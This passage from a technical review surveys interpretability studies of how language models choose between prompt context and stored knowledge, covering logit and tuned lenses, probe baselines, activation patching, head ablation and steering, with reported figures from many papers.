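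Decoding early skips the later layers, so this result alone does not show which of their components lowered accuracy. Halawi and colleagues therefore disabled parts of the late layers. Accuracy rose to 47.6% when they disabled the attention heads but barely changed when they disabled the MLPs. They then used only a toy task to pick five heads that attended to the wrong labels of similar examples. Removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the two conditions. This is much better evidence of overwriting than the lens curve, because it identifies components that do it.

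Early decoding helped less in other models, gaining 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error. Even GPT-J's 47.7% is far below the 64% it reached at the same layer with correct labels, so the right answer was often missing in the middle of the network too. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found no early lead for the right answer in a related task, where models had to name the rule behind some examples. With one corrupted example, confidence in the right and wrong rules rose sharply together in the late layers.

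Later layers can also discard the prompt's answer. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the false sentence "Apple A5 is developed by Google" and asked who created the chip. "Google" ranked first at the 26th of 32 layers (relative depth 0.81), but the model answered "Apple". Across a larger set of such prompts, the log-probability that the lens assigned to the prompt's answer rose through the middle layers, then levelled off or fell.

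Answering from the best intermediate layer raised the share of exact context answers from 57.7% to 67.5%. The gain came from questions where the passage did not match the model's own knowledge. Where it did match, using the intermediate layer lowered the score from 90.1% to 86.4%, so the late layers help on those questions.

Yuan and colleagues got a better result, 73.9%, by multiplying the vector at a chosen layer by five and then running the remaining layers. Those layers normalise their input, so their outputs stay roughly the same size and count for about a fifth as much relative to the enlarged vector. The method therefore mostly reduces the influence of the late layers. Its success supports the claim that those layers pull the answer away from the prompt, but it does not show that the model had already chosen the prompt at the amplified layer.

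Counts of such reversals are easy to overinterpret. In *CoRect* (2026), the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was later overtaken in 282 of 500 cases. A fair comparison would also count how often a wrong answer ranked first and was later overtaken. In 128 of the 282 cases, the correct answer led until the last step. These cases are the least reliable evidence, because Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the vectors often change sharply at the final layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies models counting letters, applies the lens twice per layer, before the attention heads and before the MLP. This narrows down which component suppresses an answer, but the same uncertainty about the final layer remains.

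### Answers that appear only at the end

Gao (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *MechLens*, that correct answers become readable only near the end of the network. For the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gao recorded the layer at which the first token of the correct answer entered the logit lens's top ten. Depending on the model, between 27% and 93% of correct answers did not enter the top ten before the last layer. The average depth of entry was more than 80% of the way through the network in every model.

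Much of that average comes from the scoring method. When an answer never enters the top ten, Gao assigns it to the last layer, without checking that it reaches the top ten there. The last column below excludes those answers. It is calculated from the published averages and percentages and gives depth as a share of the total number of layers.

| Model | Never in top ten before the last layer | Average depth, all answers | Average depth without those answers |
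|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93% | 0.96 | about 0.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Many of the answers left out probably never emerge. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B preferred the correct answer only 19% to 22% of the time. In Gao's control on sentiment classification, Pythia and Gemma could not do the task without examples, and 100% of their correct answers counted as late. The measure gives the same score to an answer that emerges late and one that the model does not have.

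The control is more informative for models that can do the task. Only 0.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's sentiment answers and 2.0% of Mistral's were late, so these models do not produce every kind of answer late. Gao concludes that lateness is specific to recalling facts. That may be right, but a fair test would need facts the models demonstrably know. Chat training also reduced lateness, with the share of late answers falling from 86% in Qwen2.5-7B to 37% in its instruction-tuned version.

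### Is the lateness in the model or the lens?

Gao repeated the Qwen2.5-7B measurement with a tuned lens and found that 85.7% of answers were late, against 85.9% with the logit lens. These similar totals are weaker evidence than they seem that the lens is not responsible for the late answers, because the two lenses often disagreed on which answers were late. They gave the same layer for only 74.9% of answers, a figure that includes every answer that was late under both. At least 11% of answers were therefore late under the logit lens and earlier under the tuned lens, and almost as many changed the other way. The averages also imply that the early answers appeared around layer 8 with the tuned lens and layer 23 with the logit lens.

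*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a larger correction. The logit lens decoded the middle layers accurately only 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 30% to 36% for a tuned lens. In one example, the model has to supply "worst" as the opposite of "best". The logit lens showed the relevant computation only in the model's last layers, 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it six layers earlier. The word "worst" itself still became the top prediction only in those last layers, so the model did settle on the word late, even though the logit lens missed the earlier preparation.

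The correction was smaller in *Darkness Visible* (2026), which compared the lenses on about 205,000 tokens of text in a 12-layer model. Around the middle layers, the tuned lens raised the share of correct top predictions from 10.8% to 19.0%. Its advantage shrank over the last few layers and disappeared at the final one. Accuracy rose fastest in the later layers with either lens.

Part of the delay in lens readings is probably real. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads in the upper layers carry a recalled fact to the final token, and the lens cannot show the fact there before it arrives.

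The rank an answer must reach to be counted affects how late it seems to appear at least as much as the choice of lens does. When Gao required first place instead of the top ten, all of Qwen2.5-7B's answers counted as late. When the top hundred was enough, 65% did. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ranked only the four answer options against each other, which can reveal a preference among them even when thousands of irrelevant words score higher. This helps explain why they found stability in Llama-3.1-8B just past the middle layers, while Gao found that the average answer in the same model appears above 0.9 of its depth. The tasks also differ, because the prompt already contains the option letters but usually doesn't contain the fact being asked for.

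### What a probe's accuracy means

Researchers can use a probe to test for any property they can label, including those a lens would miss because they don't translate into words. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers train it on some examples and test it on others, usually with one probe per layer, then plot accuracy against depth.

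High accuracy can come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with ELMo, an older language model, and probes that labelled each word's part of speech. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

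selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on the random labels.

Comparing layers by selectivity can also change which one looks best. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer can more easily identify individual words and memorise their usual labels. Raw accuracy may therefore peak at the layer where a probe can most easily use a shortcut.

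*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word a fixed random label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly separate their effects.

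Even without a control task, a probe should be compared with simpler methods. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on internal activations to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. With logit-lens features, they reached 78.2% accuracy for Llama-3-8B. Always guessing the more common outcome gave 69.9%, and asking the model how confident it was in its answer gave 78.9%. For Llama-2-13B, the classifier did much better than asking, with 77.9% against 59.9%. Tuned-lens features did no better than logit-lens features in any model where Liu and colleagues compared them.

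### Signals of a conflict and of the source

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) report the best-known probe results on knowledge conflicts in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They gave Llama-3-8B questions with a passage that either agreed with its stored answer or contradicted it, and trained probes at the final prompt token to tell the two cases apart. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14 (relative depth 0.45). After layer 14, probes on the separate outputs of attention and MLPs did clearly worse than probes on the whole residual stream, which suggests that later layers add little new information about the conflict.

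A second set of probes, applied only to contradicting passages, predicted whether the model would answer from the context or from memory. Their performance improved until layer 16, where it reached 0.52. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model first detects a conflict and then decides which source to use.

The peaks are weak evidence for that order. The two sets of probes had different tasks and examples, and a harder distinction may take more layers to become readable even if the network processes both at once. The probes could also rely on shortcuts. The main dataset creates conflicts by swapping one name in a real passage, so a probe could detect that the name fits the passage badly rather than that it conflicts with memory. A model may also keep its own answer more often for famous subjects, in which case a probe that detects fame would predict the source before the model had selected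 it. However, the second peak is at the upper end of the range of layers where Minder and colleagues intervened to switch the source in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so the middle of the network is a reasonable place to look.

Zhao and colleagues also found a difference that can be measured without a trained probe. From layer 20 to layer 30, the residual stream was more skewed when the model followed the passage, with a few entries holding more of the vector's total size. This difference appears well after the source becomes predictable, so it may result from using the prompt.

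Context can also change the direction that a probe has to look for. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models to write in support of a statement or against it, with and without a relevant document. At each layer they subtracted the vector that preceded a false completion from the one that preceded a true completion, and called the difference a truth vector. They then measured the angle θ between the truth vectors with and without the document:

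cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

In the early layers, the two were close to perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In two smaller models, it reached its minimum at layers 20 to 25. In later layers the angle mostly stayed the same, but in three of the four models it grew again when the document contradicted the model's knowledge.

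The angle matters for any probe that researchers train on prompts without documents and then apply to prompts with them. At 60°, such a probe would pick up half of the new signal, and at 90° none of it. It should transfer best in the middle layers, although the angle never fell to zero. The angle's growth in the later layers is consistent with continued competition between the prompt and memory, as Adarsh and colleagues suggest. But their prompts told the model which side to argue, so the angle does not measure a free choice between sources.

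### When two documents disagree

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) studied models choosing between two conflicting passages in the prompt. One might say that Ireland gained independence in 1922, and the other in 1985. Small models often answer from one passage without mentioning the other. Even when asked to point out any disagreement, Qwen3.5-0.8B did so in only 35% of cases.

To find where the model favours a passage, one can take the average vector for answers based on each of two documents and subtract one average from the other. In Qwen, the resulting direction worked best at layer 13 of 24 (relative depth 0.57), where it ranked a random document-2 answer above a random document-1 answer 99.4% of the time. It did equally well with the documents in the opposite order. In Gemma-3-1B, the figure was 98.0% at layer 12 of 26. The answers varied from question to question, so the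 direction cannot simply reflect particular words.

Which token the signal is read from matters more than which layer. These figures come from the answer tokens, and in Qwen the same method worked much less well at the final prompt token. A model that starts its reply with "The first Pokémon game came out in" does not need to pick a year until the next token. Probes like those of Zhao and colleagues, which use only the final prompt token, could miss a choice made several words into the reply. But a signal that is clearest at the answer may partly record a choice the model has already made.

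Assefa and Cho therefore tested whether the direction affects the answer. At baseline, Qwen used document 2 in 51.5% of 200 cases. Pushing the residual stream along the direction raised this to 74.7% of the cases with a clear answer, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Random directions had almost no effect. Assefa and Cho also identified about 156 MLP neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, whose output contributed to the direction.

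Whether the model reports the disagreement seems to be a separate matter. The best signal of reporting was much weaker, with a ranking score of 77% in Qwen, and appeared at layer 17 just before the reply began. Assefa and Cho tested 109 cases in which the model had ignored the instruction to report the conflict and probably did not know the answer from memory. Pushing the model along the layer-17 direction made it acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of these cases, and adding a second direction at layer 23 raised this to 46. A monitor could therefore detect that the model has favoured one document even when the reply gives no sign of a disagreement.

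In a small follow-up on 30 questions, the estimated depth depended heavily on the measurement. A logit-lens comparison of the two answers' first tokens showed a preference from a median layer of 4.5, while the signal from the selected neurons appeared at layer 11. Assefa and Cho conclude that the neurons reflect a later commitment, not the start of the preference. But the early lens reading could be unreliable, because the logit lens can strongly favour particular words in early layers.

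### From readable to decided

Assuming that a model chooses its answer at the layer where the answer becomes readable can date the choice too late, as the transplants by Chen and colleagues showed. The opposite error is to assume that the model uses a signal because it is readable. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe recovered random labels from ELMo with 71% accuracy, although ELMo could not have used those labels because the experimenters invented them after it was trained. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent relationship between their geometric measures and the output probabilities of "True" and "False". In Gemma, the source direction separated the two documents almost perfectly, but pushing along it changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 cases. This result is inconclusive because the push was far smaller than in Qwen, and random directions changed the choice in only two cases.

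Some readings have causal support. Belrose and colleagues found that removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output. Halawi and colleagues' causal evidence comes from five attention heads, and Assefa and Cho's comes from steering Qwen. But Assefa and Cho steered the last 32 tokens of the prompt as well as the tokens around the start of the answer, so their result does not show whether the model makes the choice before it begins to write or while it is writing.

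## Transplanting activations to find where the source is chosen

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. It can test whether a signal readable in the activations affects the answer. The method leaves every layer in place, and the two prompts can differ in a single respect, such as an instruction about which source to trust.

### A transplant step by step

The France example needs three runs.

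- In the plain run, the prompt contains only the question, and the model favours Paris. The researcher saves the final token's vector after every layer.
- In the target run, the sentence "The capital of France is London" comes before the question, and the model favours London.
- In the patched run, the model processes the target prompt again. After one layer, say layer 16, the researcher replaces the final token's vector with the one saved after layer 16 of the plain run. The later layers then run as usual.

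Let d be the logit of Paris minus the logit of London at the end of a run. A common measure of the effect is normalised recovery:

recovery = (d_patched − d_target) / (d_plain − d_target)

If d is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the target run and 1 in the patched run, then

recovery = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

The transplant closed half the gap between the two runs, a recovery of 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the transplant changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. Here, 0.5 was enough to put Paris ahead. But recovery would also be 0.5 if the values were 2 in the plain run, −4 in the other run and −1 after the transplant, and London would still lead. Studies of source selection therefore often report how frequently the answer switches.

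Repeating the transplant at every layer gives a curve of recovery against depth. Very early transplants usually fail, because later layers can still attend to "London" in the target prompt and reintroduce it. A transplant after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because it replaces the vector that produces the output. Commitment in the causal sense is the depth at which the curve rises.

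A high recovery could mean that the vector contained the answer "Paris", or only a state that makes later layers look up the memory answer. To distinguish these, researchers could patch a vector from a question about Italy into the France run. If the model then answered "Rome", the vector carried an answer, and if it answered "Paris", the vector carried a choice of source. Researchers can also transplant smaller pieces, such as one layer's attention output, which contains only what that layer brought in from other tokens, whereas the whole vector contains everything that earlier layers have accumulated.

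### Heads that favour one answer

Researchers first searched for individual attention heads, more by scaling and removing them than by transplanting activations. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question asking for the country's capital. They applied the output matrix to the contribution of each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B to see which answer it promoted. One head in layer 15 (relative depth 0.65) consistently promoted the memorised capital, and one in layer 19 (0.83) promoted the capital given in the prompt.

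Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. Scaling the same head up had a much weaker effect, raising memory answers only to 50%.

Scaling a head by −0.7 reverses its effect. If the head normally adds 2 to the logit of the memory answer, it now subtracts 1.4, a change of 3.4, whereas silencing it would change the logit by only 2. The experiment therefore shows that reversing the head can control the answer, but not that the head normally decides it. The head mainly promotes geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to other kinds of fact, such as which company makes a product, both context and memory answers became less common. The head probably retrieves place names and has no general role in choosing a source.

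The order of the memory and context heads also varies between models. In Pythia-2.8B, the chosen heads are both in layer 17 (0.55). In GPT-2 XL, the context head is in layer 25 (0.53) and the memory head is in layer 35 (0.74), whereas in Pythia-1.4B the memory head comes first.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how information reaches the final token of GPT-2 XL, using only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. They blocked the final token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, over windows of nine layers. The final token first took in the relation from the question ("capital"), then the subject ("France"), and then, in the middle to late layers, the false sentence in the prompt.

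When the model answered from memory, blocking the false capital in that sentence made the memory answer more probable, but blocking the country's name made it less probable. The false sentence supplied the wrong city, but its mention of France also gave the model another place from which to recall the right one.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the later layers, where memory heads and context heads write opposing answers into the final token. On this account, the model gives the answer with more support, without a separate step that selects a source. They found these heads with path patching, a form of transplant that restricts a changed head's influence to chosen routes through the network. They then removed the heads that favoured the unwanted answer, a method they call PH3. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average rate of memory answers on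 questions about capital cities from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the rate of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing a head gives better evidence of its normal influence than reversing it, because removal only takes away what the head was adding.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) also looked for heads that promote each answer. According to Minder and colleagues, it found that attention plays a larger role than the MLPs in the competition at the final token. They add that intervening on the heads, as in the work by Yu's group, gave only limited control in both directions, and they take this as a sign that the heads do not capture the whole mechanism.

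### Heads that change sides

The labels "memory head" and "context head" imply that a head always supports the same source. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this by asking a 26-layer Gemma model for capitals under three conditions: with no false text, after a single false sentence, and after a coherent passage supporting the false answer.

Removing almost any attention or MLP block made the memory answer less probable in the first condition and more probable in the third. This is partly expected, because the memory answer is already very likely without false text and has a probability of about 0.03 after a coherent passage, so most disturbances can only move it in one direction.

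The results for individual heads are more telling. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the context answer's probability by 13 percentage points after a single false sentence but lowered it by 17 points after a coherent passage. A head in layer 13 reversed in the same way, from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 13. The other two of the four most influential heads, in layers 8 and 15, kept their direction, so the reversals are not just what happens when any head goes missing. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context answer was working against it.)

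Removing more heads did not always raise the probability of the memory answer further. With a coherent passage, removing the best single head raised it from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each of the ten had raised the probability when removed alone, but removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

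Li and colleagues illustrate this with a toy transformer of two layers, each with one head. It has to learn both factual recall and copying a word that appeared earlier in the text. They show that one second-layer head can learn both tasks. When a prompt calls for both, the head outputs the recalled fact if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise copies from the text. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it turns each into an output. With C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 2, copying wins by 7.4 to 5.4. The same head produces either answer, and no separate component makes the choice.

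Removing the first layer's head in this toy model stops the copying, so the second head becomes a pure recall head. A researcher who labelled both as context heads and removed both would also lose the recalled fact.

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid this problem. It first uses four examples to find about five heads whose scaling helps the desired source under every type of conflict. It then runs the prompt once without interference and saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output:

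new output = output in second run + β × output saved from first run

A negative β suppresses a head's original contribution. Because the correction comes from the undisturbed run, it does not depend on how changes in earlier layers affect the head. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers from memory across six kinds of fact, including capitals and company founders. JuNe is the same method without the second run, and the PH3 figures are for the version that used 200 examples to find its heads.

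| Method | Gemma, one false sentence | Gemma, coherent passage | Llama-2-7B, one false sentence | Llama-2-7B, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11.3 | 0.2 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to use memory | 29.6 | 10.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| PH3 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| JuNe (one run) | 59.4 | 52.7 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE (two runs) | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE's advantage over PH3 on Llama-2 comes almost entirely from coherent passages, the condition in which some heads switch between favouring stored knowledge and favouring the context. JuICE selected its heads using only questions about capitals, but they also worked for the other kinds of fact. The method can also make a model favour the context, and it raised Gemma's average score from 45.0% to 66.2% on five tests that reward following the prompt.

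The memory answer can therefore still be recovered even when a model almost never gives it. But JuICE only requires heads that reliably affect the answer, whatever layer they are in, so it does not identify a layer where the model chooses.

### Choosing the source before loading the answer

Minder and colleagues studied whole layers instead of individual heads, using prompts that isolate the choice between context and stored knowledge. The two prompts in a pair contain the same false passage and question, but one adds "Ignore the context" and the other adds "Only listen to the context". Their main measure, pair accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored poorly at first, so they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples and studied the tuned version.

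They transplanted only attention outputs, and only at the final token. A 32-layer model has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible sets of layers, too many to test, so they used a search algorithm. It transplants layers from the bottom up until the other run's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 at some depth, then drops the lowest layers that aren't needed. If later layers suppress the new answer, it transplants those too.

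They used a patchscope to read the answer at intermediate depths. A patchscope inserts a vector into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words, so it doesn't assume, as the logit lens does, that middle and final layers represent words in the same way.

The group ran three versions of the experiment, each with a different contrast between the two prompts.

| What differs between the prompts | Example of the switch | Attention layers that carry it |
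|---|---|---|
| The instruction | London to Paris, or the reverse | 12 to 16 |
| The country in the question, with an instruction to ignore the context | Rome to Paris | 13 to 18, plus 24 |
| The capital in the false passage, with an instruction to follow it | Rome to London | 24 and later are enough |

The context answer becomes probable only after layer 24, so it seems that layers 12 to 16 set the source and later layers load the answer. Neither answer could be transplanted without layer 24, and Minder and colleagues suggest that this layer reads which source was chosen and loads the matching answer.

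This order is clearer for the context answer than for the memory answer. The layers that carry the memory answer start at 13 and overlap with those that carry the instruction's effect. When the group transplanted the memory answer without layer 24, the answer's probability peaked between layers 17 and 23 and then fell. The network may therefore start to carry "Paris" forward while it is still selecting a source, and layer 24 may determine whether "Paris" stays probable.

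Transplanting the final token's entire vector supports the broad sequence. The instruction's effect transferred after layer 16, the memory answer mostly after layer 18 and fully after layer 24, and the context answer between layers 24 and 28. MLPs at the final token seem to matter less than attention. Replacing all of their outputs gave the transplanted memory answer a probability of at most 54%, at layer 27, while replacing the outputs of only seven attention layers gave it 86% at the same layer. MLPs at earlier tokens may still have retrieved the memory answer, since this experiment did not change them.

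The results point to a region in the middle of the network, but the exact layer numbers are less certain. Other sets of layers could produce the same switch, and an earlier version of the paper gave slightly different numbers, which the group had found by hand.

### One direction that sets the source

The group then looked for the choice in a single direction of the final token's vector after layer 16, the last layer of the range that switched the source. Writing u for a direction of length 1, the intervention is

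h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

This replaces the component of the vector h along u with the value c. If that component is 4, setting c to −6 shifts h by −10 units along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. To find u, Minder and colleagues swapped this component between paired runs and adjusted the direction until the swap tended to produce the other run's answer.

They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and set the value by hand to 6 for the context answer and −6 for the memory answer. Pair accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% when the tuned model received written instructions. The same two values worked across different questions, so the direction cannot encode a particular answer such as "Paris". This is good evidence that the network can represent the choice of source separately from the answer.

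This direction was at least partly present before fine-tuning. The direction found in the tuned model gave 73% pair accuracy in the untuned instruct model, well above what that model achieved with written instructions. It also worked well in the base model, the version before any chat training, when the prompt included ten solved examples. Without examples, the base model scored 0%. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far the two written instructions separated the values along the direction. The group found similarly effective directions in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

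The design limits what these results show about ordinary conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge. Training selected the direction for its ability to switch answers when the prompt said which source to trust, so a model might choose differently without that instruction.

The other limitation is that every transplant took place at the final token, where attention outputs contain information already computed at earlier tokens. In these prompts the instruction comes before the question, so the model could already have used the instruction when processing the token "France" in the question. Layers 12 to 16 may partly be copying a decision made at an earlier token to the final one.

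### An earlier choice at the entity

Researchers can study what happens at those earlier tokens using models that process both images and text, because a prompt can name a building or show a photograph of it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven such models a false written statement, then the entity's name or image, and then a question. They kept only cases where the model could recognise the image and recall the fact correctly from both the name and the image. The table gives the percentage of answers that came from memory for two kinds of fact.

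| Model | Building's country, named | Building's country, shown | Artwork's artist, named | Artwork's artist, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2 | 83 | 6 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 | 35 | 4 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35 | 56 | 15 | 24 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89 | 99 | 26 | 75 |

Gemma-3-12B almost always accepted a false location for a building when the building was named, but usually rejected it when the building was pictured. It showed no such difference for buildings' architects or celebrities' birth years, where it almost always followed the false statement.

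Paraselli and colleagues traced the gap to the tokens that represent the entity, using one model from each family. They first disabled the MLPs at those tokens, five layers at a time, and measured

M = log P(memory answer) − log P(context answer)

Disabling early-to-middle MLPs lowered M considerably for pictured entities, moving the models towards the context answer. The effect was largest in the early layers of Gemma and Qwen and around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. It was much smaller for named entities. The MLPs seemed to be recalling the stored fact for images but contributing little for names.

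This could mean that MLPs recall less from names than from images. To test that, the group stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the false statement, from the first layer up to a varying cutoff. This raised M sharply for named entities, shifting the models towards memory, but had little effect for pictured ones. When the group repeated the masking but reset the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from the normal run, most of the rise disappeared. Attention to the false statement had therefore been reducing recall in the MLPs that came after it.

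They attribute the difference to timing. A name quickly becomes recognisable as the subject of the false statement, so attention can connect the two early enough to suppress recall. An image's tokens take more layers to represent the same entity, and by then the MLPs have recalled the stored fact.

They tested this with back-patching, which moves an activation to an earlier layer. They took the image's vectors from the second half of the network, where the model had already recognised the entity, and inserted them at the first layer. These vectors came from a run without the false statement, so they could not contain the false answer. In all three models, the rate of answers from memory fell towards the rate seen when the entity was named, although in Ministral the gap narrowed only with vectors from the later layers. Vectors from Ministral's last few layers also produced more answers that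 matched neither the prompt nor the model's stored knowledge.

The back-patching results support the timing account better than the MLP results do. Disabling MLPs at an image's tokens may stop a model from recognising the building, leaving it little to rely on except the false statement. Back-patching makes the recognised entity available earlier and leaves the MLPs working.

Slow recognition does not affect every model this way. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap, and the same masking experiment suggested that the model suppressed recall for both names and images. Size alone probably does not explain the difference, because the gap persisted in the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

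Part of the choice can therefore take place at the entity, before competing answers reach the final token. In the France prompt, attention from the second "France" back to "London" could weaken the recall of "Paris" at that token. A transplant at the final token would detect the result only once attention had carried it there, so it could place the choice in too late a layer.

JuICE and the layer-16 direction can restore the memory answer, so this suppression can't erase it completely in every model. Word order may help explain why. These models process text from left to right, so the first "France" in "The capital of France is London" cannot attend to "London", and the MLPs at that position can recall "Paris" without interference from it. That would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that the country's name in the false sentence supports the memory answer, although neither group tested the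 combination.

### Does a clean location require a larger model?

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, also transplanted activations at an entity, but they studied definitions instead of facts. They told models that the days of the week followed a new order, with Monday coming after Wednesday, for example, and asked which day came after a given one. At one layer, they replaced the vector for the day in the question with the vector for a different day from the same prompt.

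Suppose the question is about Friday and the transplanted vector comes from a prompt about Monday. If the model answers with the day after Monday in the new order, it has read the day's identity from that layer and applied the prompt's definition. If it answers "Tuesday", it has applied the usual order. The experiment locates the depth at which the day's identity still affects the answer. It does not transplant the choice between the two orders, because both vectors come from prompts with the same definition.

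The table gives the share of transplants that produced the right next day under each order, at whichever layer worked best. Guessing would give 0.14. In the last column, a layer is "clean" if the transplant worked at least 90% of the time under the new order and inserting the same vector at a neighbouring token worked less than 20% of the time. Depth is given as a share of the total number of layers.

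| Model | New order | Usual order | Deepest clean layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.90 | 0.00 | None |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.89 | 0.48 | None |
| Gemma-4 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 1.00 | None |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.89 | 1.00 | None |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

On this test, only the three larger models had a clean location. In the smaller ones, the transplant worked only in early layers and often worked at the wrong token too, which suggests that the model had not yet tied the day to its place in the question. A random vector of matching size produced the expected day only as often as guessing would, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the successes.

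The agreement at 0.45 is only approximate, because David and Fomin tested the same nine depths in every model, including 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 but no depths between them. The deepest clean layer could therefore lie anywhere from 0.45 to just below 0.60. The 90% cutoff also makes the contrast between sizes look sharper than it is, since two of the smaller models reached 89% under the new order. David and Fomin give a range for the model size at which clean locations appear.

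Larger models followed the new definition more consistently. David and Fomin took each model's vectors for the seven days from the final prompt token, three-quarters of the way through the network. They then measured how well the distances between these vectors matched the new order and the usual one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.67 for the new order and −0.01 for the usual one, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.10 and 0.44. In Gemma-4 31B, the vector at the day's own token still reflected the usual order, and the new order became dominant only towards the end of the sentence. So for redefined words, the prompt's version can become dominant after the entity's token, whereas Paraselli and colleagues found early suppression for named entities.

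Locating where a model selects its source does not always require a large model. Llama-3.1-8B formed no usable version of the new weekly order in David and Fomin's tests, but after fine-tuning it on their own task, Minder and colleagues could switch its source between the prompt and stored knowledge by intervening at layers 12 to 16, at relative depths of 0.39 to 0.52. A model's size may determine whether it can use a redefinition at all, and source selection can be located only in a model that can.

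## Whether the layer that reveals the choice is the layer to change

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. For source selection, the direction v can be the average final-token vector for context answers minus the average for memory answers, much as Assefa and Cho compared two documents. With a strength α that the researcher chooses, the edit after layer ℓ is

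h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + αv

and the remaining layers run as usual. Unlike a transplant, steering with a large α can push the model into states that no prompt produces.

The layer where a behaviour is located may not be the best layer at which to change it. Researchers often locate a behaviour by probing or transplanting, then steer at the same layer because they infer that steering will work best there. But a vector added after layer 5 is still in the residual stream at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it, so an edit could work at a layer where probes don't detect the behaviour and transplants have no effect.

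### Editing facts where they are not stored

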